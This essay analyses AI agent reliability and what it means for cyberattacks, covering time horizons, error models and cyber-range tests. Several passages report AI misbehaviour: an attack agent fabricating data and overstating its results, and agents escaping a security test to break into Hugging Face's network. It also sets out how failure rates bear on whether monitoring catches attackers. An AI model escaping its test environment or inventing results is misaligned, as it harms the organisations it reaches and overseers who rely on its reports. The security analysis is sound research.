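The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that its measure doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The index can be used to compare models released years apart, even when the older ones fail every task in the newest tests and the newer ones pass every task in the oldest. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning, so it is more useful for tracking the speed of progress than for deciding whether an agent can do a particular job.

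The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch's estimate that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months.

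This fits METR's recent trend but is not fully independent evidence for it, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR has tested. Analysts also use the rule to estimate horizons beyond the 16-hour limit. Naam describes one such estimate, in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. No test with enough tasks of that length has confirmed this estimate.

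There are signs that progress at Anthropic has recently sped up again. METR examined the company's internal data and, according to Naam, estimated that Anthropic's own capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around this estimate is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

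Outsiders can't check that judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also notes that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. While a company is catching up, its models can improve faster than the industry's best model does, so the planner should not simply halve the doubling time for the whole field.

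The measurements most relevant to security teams come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, separately from its trials on simulated networks. It first estimated that these horizons double every eight months, and by May 2026 it had revised this estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first estimate implies eightfold growth and the second about 34-fold. A defender who had budgeted on the first estimate would have had to revise the plan substantially soon afterwards.

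### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and context from earlier work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The people METR times are also new to each task. An engineer who already knows the software might finish a two-hour task much sooner, so a two-hour horizon can correspond to much less than two hours of her own work.

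Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, using less detailed data. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A planner therefore can't apply the software figure to, say, persuading an employee to reveal a password.

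The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which may explain why coding has improved faster than tasks that require judgement. Many steps in breaking into a network can also be checked, since an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, so slower progress on judgement gives defenders only limited reassurance.

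The strongest contrary evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for agents on its researchers' real tasks from January to July, and Naam read the chart as essentially flat. In his November essay, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. He finds that the horizons projected from the capability index are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

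Some of that gap comes from how human working time is measured. Naam acknowledges that an expert may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Even after correcting for a full tenfold difference, the projections would still be three to four times too long, so he is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in a research lab.

His September reading of the trend has held up less well. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers March to October and uses a revised method. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

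METR's curve roughly converts these percentages into time horizons. If the two groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. It doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Naam's main complaint in November was that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts implied. This calculation supports his complaint, and it also suggests that the 50% horizon grew quickly over the same period. But the calculation uses only four percentages, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

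OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if the researchers handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

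## Does growing capability make agents reliable?

Agents get better at any given task as their capability grows, but each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes a long time. The simplest model of how agents fail implies a little over a year per nine if time horizons double every four months, and almost two years if they double every seven. METR's measurements suggest it takes longer. Agents also repeat some mistakes on every attempt, so retrying doesn't fix them.

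### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

Small gains in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about half of all 69-step tasks. At 99.5%, it completes about half of all 138-step tasks.

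Real agents repair some of their mistakes. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and correct the code. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, that rate rises to 99.9%, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%.

But an agent can only repair a mistake it notices. When the airline's database rejects a payment method, the agent can try another, but nothing alerts it to a wrong baggage charge. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the agent bases each step on its record of earlier steps.

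### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results. Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, measured a task by the time a person would need for it and assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of that time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

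S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task but only a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so it can't reach a 16-hour horizon by doing one after the other.

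To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t = T50 × log₂(1/q)

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its other columns show how long it would take the best agents to improve from 50% to each success rate on a task of fixed length.

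| Success rate | Longest task if T50 is 12 hours | Doublings needed from 50% | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |
| 99.999% | 0.6 seconds | 16.1 | 64 months | 113 months |

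The same formula gives the time needed to add another nine of reliability. When a task is much shorter than T50, the chance of failing it is roughly 0.69 × t/T50, so each doubling of T50 halves the failures. Another nine means a tenth as many failures, which takes about 3.3 doublings because 2^3.3 is about 10. That takes 13 months if T50 doubles every four months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven, which Ord rounds to two years.

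People who use agents may not notice this progress. By the time the best agent completes 99% of ten-minute tasks, it can also complete half of 12-hour tasks, and some users will have moved on to those. If they always assign the longest tasks the agent has an even chance of completing, half their tasks will keep failing year after year, however much the agent improves at shorter ones.

### Measured horizons fall off faster

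When Ord proposed the model, the best agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Given the noise in METR's data, that was close enough to the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts.

The half-life model fits later AI models much less well. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on its older task set, was a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Some of this gap came from the software error that METR corrected in March 2026, which had made 80% horizons too short. But the ratio is still about 0.1 in the corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

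The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. Its success rate across all tasks is 50% at 2 hours 27 minutes and 80% at 22 minutes. The ratio of the second time to the first is 0.15, even though the half-life model holds exactly for each kind of task. At 22 minutes the agent fails 40% of the hard tasks and fewer than 1% of the easy ones, so almost all its failures on short tasks are on hard ones.

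In this example, the agent reaches 99% on easy tasks up to 44 minutes long, but on hard tasks only up to 26 seconds long. An operator who could tell easy tasks from hard ones would gain more by giving the agent only the easy ones than by waiting several years for a better model. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian allow for such differences by giving each task its own difficulty, which varies around the level expected for its length.

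Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, but in February 2026 he settled on another explanation. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate because a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. The curve's extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if failures become rarer as a task goes on. The fitted value was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

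The curve alone can't show that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce any curve of the kind METR fits, as long as its slope β is no more than 1. The same applies to the results for people, which Ord found intriguing. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, while a constant failure rate would give a 12-hour success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25%, which is an arithmetic error.) People may recover from mistakes better than agents do, or the figures may combine results from stronger and weaker engineers.

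Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. With a constant failure rate, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. Zhao estimates from METR's data that, for the leading models, completing a task twice is typically only as hard as completing a task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long once. So an agent that has completed a task once is more likely to complete it again than the half-life model implies. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's count, in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

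Zhao wrote the preprint alone and relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code. Its estimates depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, such as that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. In the newer data, the evidence against a constant failure rate disappears when the analysis uses only tasks on which METR timed people. Still, Zhao finds no sign in any version of the analysis that failures become rarer as a task goes on, so a good first hour is no reason for an operator to relax supervision.

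### What another nine really costs

If the measured curves are right, adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting failures tenfold, takes more than 3.3 doublings of the horizon. In METR's formula, the chance of failing a short task is roughly (t/h)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. Each doubling then removes only about a third of the failures on short tasks, so another nine takes 5.5 doublings. That is 22 months at the faster pace and 39 months at the slower one.

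This estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. Ord gives some support for this assumption, since k changed little between model generations while the overall failure rate fell.

The curves are a poor guide to very high success rates, though. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a β of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, compared with ten minutes in the half-life model. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% and 80% horizons moved closer together, implying a 99% horizon of around four minutes. A handful of failures on easy tasks can therefore change the estimated 99% horizon more than tenfold.

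Ord comes to a similar conclusion by comparing METR's curve with the more flexible one from survival analysis. They fit the data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". An airline that needs 99% reliability should test the agent on its own requests, because METR's data won't show whether the agent is that reliable.

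### Is reliability a separate problem?

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability needs its own research because it improved so little in their tests while accuracy rose. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably. The group suspects that developers deliberately trained for them but can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret. According to the group's blog post, continuing the current trend won't deliver the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that high-stakes automation needs.

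Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability as much as the steady and the erratic airline agent, so reliability has to be measured separately. The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and if it always reports 100% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect and researchers will keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

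Their reply is convincing for agents at the limit of their abilities, but less so for a company with a fixed job to do. The airline's baggage charges are no harder to calculate after researchers write a new benchmark. The objection also doesn't depend on agents becoming perfect, because in the half-life model every increase in the time horizon reduces failures on the airline's requests.

The Princeton scores also leave out some of the benefit of capability, because the group designed them to be independent of accuracy. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash a year later, the failure rate on GAIA fell from 53% to 21%. Most operators would call that a large gain in reliability, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.73 to 0.84.

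This pair of models also allows a rough check on the half-life model. A year of progress should raise the older model's 46.7% accuracy to 91% if T50 doubles every four months, or to 79% if it doubles every seven. The newer model achieved 79%. The match may be luck, especially as GPT-5.5, which is newer still, manages only 62.8%, but it suggests that the airline shouldn't assume the fastest software trend applies to its own work. Even if the seven-month pace continued and the half-life model held, an agent at 79% would need about four and a half more years to reach 99.9%.

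The dispute is over whether the last few failures have the same causes as the first. Extrapolation assumes that every kind of failure becomes rarer at the same rate, but any kind that declines more slowly will eventually account for most failures. Suppose 1% of passengers phrase a request so ambiguously that the agent has to guess, and it guesses wrong. Better planning and the ability to handle longer tasks won't raise its success rate above 99%. The agent would have to learn to ask passengers what they meant, and developers may have to train it to do so.

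Greater capability may even reduce some aspects of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. The measure itself may explain part of this result, since a small model that fails the same questions every time scores well on consistency. Even so, an operator can't assume that a larger model will be more consistent. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

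On balance, growing capability should keep reducing failures on short, clearly specified tasks, and planners can count on some of that improvement. The Princeton group has the stronger argument about reliability of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), because nobody has measured agents at those levels across a wide range of work, and the trends we would have to extrapolate come from success rates of 50% to 80%.

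### When the agent makes the same mistake every time

If failures were independent, an operator could compensate for low reliability by running the agent several times. She could have software check each result and retry the failures, or she could take a majority vote among the answers. Neither method works on a task that the agent gets wrong every time.

*Consistency Amplifies*, a paper from March 2026, examined this question on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. Three models attempted ten tasks five times each. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 58% of its attempts, GPT-5 in 32% and Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, in 4%. The more accurate a model was, the less it varied between runs.

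However, 71% of Claude's failures came from tasks on which it made the same wrong assumption in all five runs. The paper concludes that consistency amplifies whatever interpretation the agent starts with, right or wrong. An agent that misunderstands a bug report and then works carefully will produce the same wrong repair each time.

The percentage comes from very little data. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, so 71% is 15 failures, which could come from three tasks failed five times each. All ten tasks appear to come from astropy, a software library for astronomers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) extended the comparison to four models and 50 tasks from five projects, and the ranking by consistency stayed the same. That supports the link between consistency and accuracy, but it doesn't show how common repeated misreadings are. The 83% of METR cases with identical results are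 better evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks, though they include the tasks that agents always pass.

Even moderate clustering of errors limits how much repeated runs can help. If an airline agent handles 80% of requests correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five runs would be right 94% of the time. But if 70% of its failures come from requests that it misreads on every run, the vote gets all of those requests wrong. They make up 14% of the total, so the success rate rises only to about 86%, and even a hundred runs per request wouldn't raise it above that.

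Retrying has the same limit, but with a good check the airline learns which requests the agent can't handle and can pass them to staff. A vote gives no such warning when all five runs agree on the wrong refund. The agreement looks like confidence, so an operator who sends only disputed cases for review will let that refund through.

Repeated failures are at least reproducible. If the agent misreads the same clause of the refund policy every time, rewriting the clause may fix every affected request. The airline could also have a second model, from another developer, read the request independently, but this would help only if that model didn't misread the clause in the same way.

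### Which improvements are established

The evidence that agents have become more reliable is strongest for software tasks of a fixed length. In METR's original results, as Ord notes, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, so the gains were not limited to tasks on which agents succeed only half the time. There is less evidence that reliability has improved in real work. OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks suggest that the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October 2026, while the 80% horizon barely grew.

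Rabanser and colleagues also found that recent models follow rules better and are better calibrated, though a language model judged whether rules were broken. Operators still can't rely on agents to identify their own failures.

Showing that a new model is more reliable requires repeated runs. On a set of question-answering tasks, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that testing each question only once changed the ranking of four models 29.3% of the time. A buyer who compares an old and a new agent on one run each could easily pay for an apparent improvement that a second run would reverse.

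## Do attackers need a reliable agent?

Many attackers don't need a reliable agent. They can profit from one that usually fails, as long as attempts are cheap, successes are easy to recognise and nobody steps in after a failure. Reliability matters more when an attacker wants a specific target and has to stay unnoticed.

Agents also became much better at simulated attacks during 2026. In April, the best agent completed an attack in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer agents completed a harder attack in every attempt. Nobody was defending the network in either test.

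### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose an attacker's agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92%. If a company's own agent fails in 5% of its tasks, the same calculation gives a 92% chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks. The company's agent is far more reliable, but the attacker is more likely to get one success than the company is to complete all 50 tasks without a failure. How much this matters depends on the stakes, since one break-in may pay for the attacker's whole campaign, while the company's one failure may be a misfiled document.

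The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In METR's data, an agent's runs on the same task mostly ended the same way, and attacks may well follow the same pattern. In the extreme case, the agent can always break into one network in 20 and never into the others. Fifty attempts on a single network then have a 5% chance of success, the same as one attempt, but one attempt on each of 50 networks still has a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. An attacker who will rob anyone can therefore make up for failures by trying other networks, while one who wants a particular company's research can't count on retrying.

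Some attackers already spread their attempts this way. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI warning about Artex, an open-source tool that turns almost any language model into an attacking agent. The FBI said Artex lets people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two campaigns. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 200 organisations that a Chinese espionage group had targeted and at least nine that it had broken into, or about 4%. In the other campaign, attackers tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers of the IT company ConnectWise. Another security company, Huntress, identified at least 162 victims, or about 7%.

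These rates are close to the 5% in the example, but other reports contradict them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts CrowdStrike's count of breached targets at about 140, and UA.News' *FBI* reports that the attackers got into the systems of all 2,250 ConnectWise customers. The true success rates could be many times higher. Even if the lowest figures are right, the attackers claimed 162 victims in a single campaign with a method that failed more than nine times out of ten.

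### When the defender notices a failure

A failed attempt uses some computing and may alert the defender. The computing is often the smaller problem. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, the average cost per success is $200. Some attackers don't pay that. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found an operation that used stolen access keys for AI models to run its search for more keys.

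To include the defender, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails without consequences and the attacker tries again. Because those harmless failures only delay the outcome, the chance of success before the defender ends the campaign is

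p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table applies the formula to three agents. It assumes that the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

If nobody is monitoring the network, all three agents eventually get in, though the weaker ones take longer. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the attacker stopped, the weakest agent's chance of getting in falls to 10%, while the strongest agent's is still 89%. Monitoring therefore works best against unreliable agents, which also gives attackers a reason to want better ones. At this level of monitoring, an agent with a 30% success rate per attempt is almost five times as likely to get in as one with a 5% rate.

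An alarm only counts towards d if somebody acts on it in time. UA.News reports that, according to the FBI, Artex intrusions can generate a lot of network traffic and set off security systems, but their speed makes it harder for specialists to respond. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Suppose half of all failed attempts set off an alarm, but staff react in time to only one alarm in five, perhaps because nobody is on duty at night. Then d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the weakest agent's chance of success rises from 10% to 34%.

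The formula understates the risk to defenders in one respect, because an attacker who loses access to one network can start again on another. But a defender may also notice a successful break-in and remove the attacker before any data leaves the network, which the formula overlooks and so overstates the risk.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

An attacker also has to know which attempts have worked. This was a problem for the group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic found that the group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means about five, the group breached roughly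 one target in six.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken the agent one to four hours. If human effort was the group's main constraint, this division of labour would let the same people do five to ten times as much.

The estimate rests on Anthropic's own records, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that security specialists were sceptical. The share of the work that was automated is also hard to interpret, because choosing the right target may take a person ten minutes and matter more than several hours of automated searching.

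The agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to check everything the agent claimed, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The obstacle is more serious when the agent's claims take longer to check. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and also claims success in a fifth of its failures. Fifty attempts then yield two or three real successes and nine or ten false ones, so about four in five of its claims are false. This hardly matters for a stolen password, because the attacker can find out at once whether it works. But it may take days to judge whether stolen documents are genuine and worth having, and a spy who relies on invented ones may be worse off than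 one who has stolen nothing.

### Agents and human novices

Unlike an espionage group, attackers with little skill can't rescue an agent that gets stuck, so we might expect them to need a more reliable agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested how much help agents now need. RAND had earlier given people a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text that proves the break-in worked.

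The participants in the earlier study included novices and people with some security training. They had eight hours and could ask the best chatbots of August 2025 for help. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. In the new study, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on two Anthropic models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and running the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process froze.

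The comparison doesn't show whether the newer models or the move from chatbot to agent made the difference, because both changed at once. A person using a chatbot has to carry out its advice, and a novice may fail at that even when the advice is good. The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the same system, which saved time and money. Some of the reported times and costs may therefore be too low for a system that nobody has attacked before.

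Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled attackers will be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. That is plausible for unmonitored systems with known weaknesses, since the practice systems were like that too. The agent also knew it had succeeded when it found the hidden text, and its failures had no consequences. These conditions are ideal for an unreliable agent. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who detect attacks and fight back.

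### A February finding and an April test

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and couldn't recover from simple errors. The report gave this unreliability as the reason autonomous attacks remained limited.

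Within weeks, Ziegler (2026) objected in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* that an attack can still succeed when one agent fails. He works at XBOW, which sells automated security testing. XBOW's system splits a job among thousands of short-lived agents with narrow tasks, and separate software checks each result. If one agent gets stuck, another starts afresh.

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12% of 20-step attacks. If software checks every step and allows up to three tries at each, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole attack 98% of the time. So an attacker can build a reliable system around an unreliable agent, provided that the tries are independent and the check is accurate.

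But retrying each step also gives the defender more failures to notice. If half of all failed steps lead the defender to shut the attacker out, the 98% falls to 34%. XBOW's record doesn't cover this case, because its customers ask it to test their systems. Ziegler acknowledges that these tests are limited in scope and are not the complete attacks the experts had in mind. His company also profits if readers believe automated attacks are advanced.

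AISI published stronger evidence in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range, or simulated network, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

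AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The improvement on each step may also have been small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

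AISI acknowledges that its ranges are small, poorly protected networks, and that the agent starts with access already gained. The ranges have no defenders and few of the tools that real companies use to detect attacks. Nothing happens to the agent if it does something that would set off an alarm. In the formula, d is therefore zero, and three successes in ten is how often the agent gets through the network when no defender is watching.

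The April test was consistent with the experts' finding about reliability, since an agent that fails seven times in ten isn't reliable. But it contradicted the idea that unreliability keeps autonomous attacks rare. An attacker whose agent succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, which would be enough against a network as exposed as The Last Ones.

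### Zero Energy

By the end of the year, the finding about reliability was also out of date, at least for undefended networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on tests in a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short.

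Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, and they concern only one network. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so retrying would not have helped an attacker who used it. Success rates on a given network can apparently go from zero to nearly 100% between one generation of models and the next, so a defender who waits for occasional successes as a warning may not get one. Even AISI, which had spent five months building the range, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

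The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems to respond to alerts.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
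- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the range's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the result as a minimum, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve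 it.

Zero Energy also gives unusually well-documented costs for a successful attack. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. No completed run failed, so failures added nothing to the cost. At $168 per run, an agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would cost an average of about $3,400 per success, which is still very little for control of a company's research network.

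*The Six-Month Warning* (Trup, 2026) gives a much steeper fall, from about $2,000 per success in April to $20 in June. Trup, an investor, attributes the figures to the testing company Irregular and says they are for a single challenge. They are second-hand and unconfirmed, so AISI's figures are safer to use.

### Staying unnoticed

None of these tests shows whether an agent can stay hidden in a monitored network. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that automation helps least in the most demanding state operations, because these depend on creativity and deception, which he considers weaknesses of AI. An agent may work faster than a human team but use crude tactics that give it away. It may also attack the wrong organisation or invent the data it was supposed to steal.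 Human supervision can prevent such errors, but attackers then lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

His main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face noticed them almost immediately with the help of its own AI agents.

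The example supports him only in part. The agents were trying to do well in a test rather than spy on anyone, so their noisiness is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its operators wanted it to be quiet. Early detection also didn't prevent damage. Trup reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure afterwards.

Zero Energy has since weakened the part of the argument about creativity. Help Net Security reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The part about deception has held up better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

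Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Astra did solve Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, so the two organisations probably mean different things by the word. AISI's configuration error and missing Windows protection may explain some of the difference.

Better agents can become harder to stop even if they get no better at evasion, because they make fewer mistakes for a defender to notice. If d stays at 0.5 while the success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 30%, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 10% to 46%. Maschmeyer's conclusion therefore depends on how often agents fail as well as on how well they hide. It could weaken quickly if results like those on Zero Energy carry over to real networks, where success can also set off alarms. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* projects that, if current trends continue, agents that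 can run a whole campaign at the level of the best state hackers could be technically feasible before the end of the decade, though it acknowledges that such projections have obvious limitations.

For now, unreliable agents are most useful for stealing passwords, money or customer records from any organisation that proves easy to attack. The attacker can try thousands of organisations, quickly see which attempts worked, and lose little when one of them raises the alarm. Unreliable agents are far less useful for staying inside one ministry's network for a year, because a single clumsy action could expose the whole operation and the attacker can't substitute another target.

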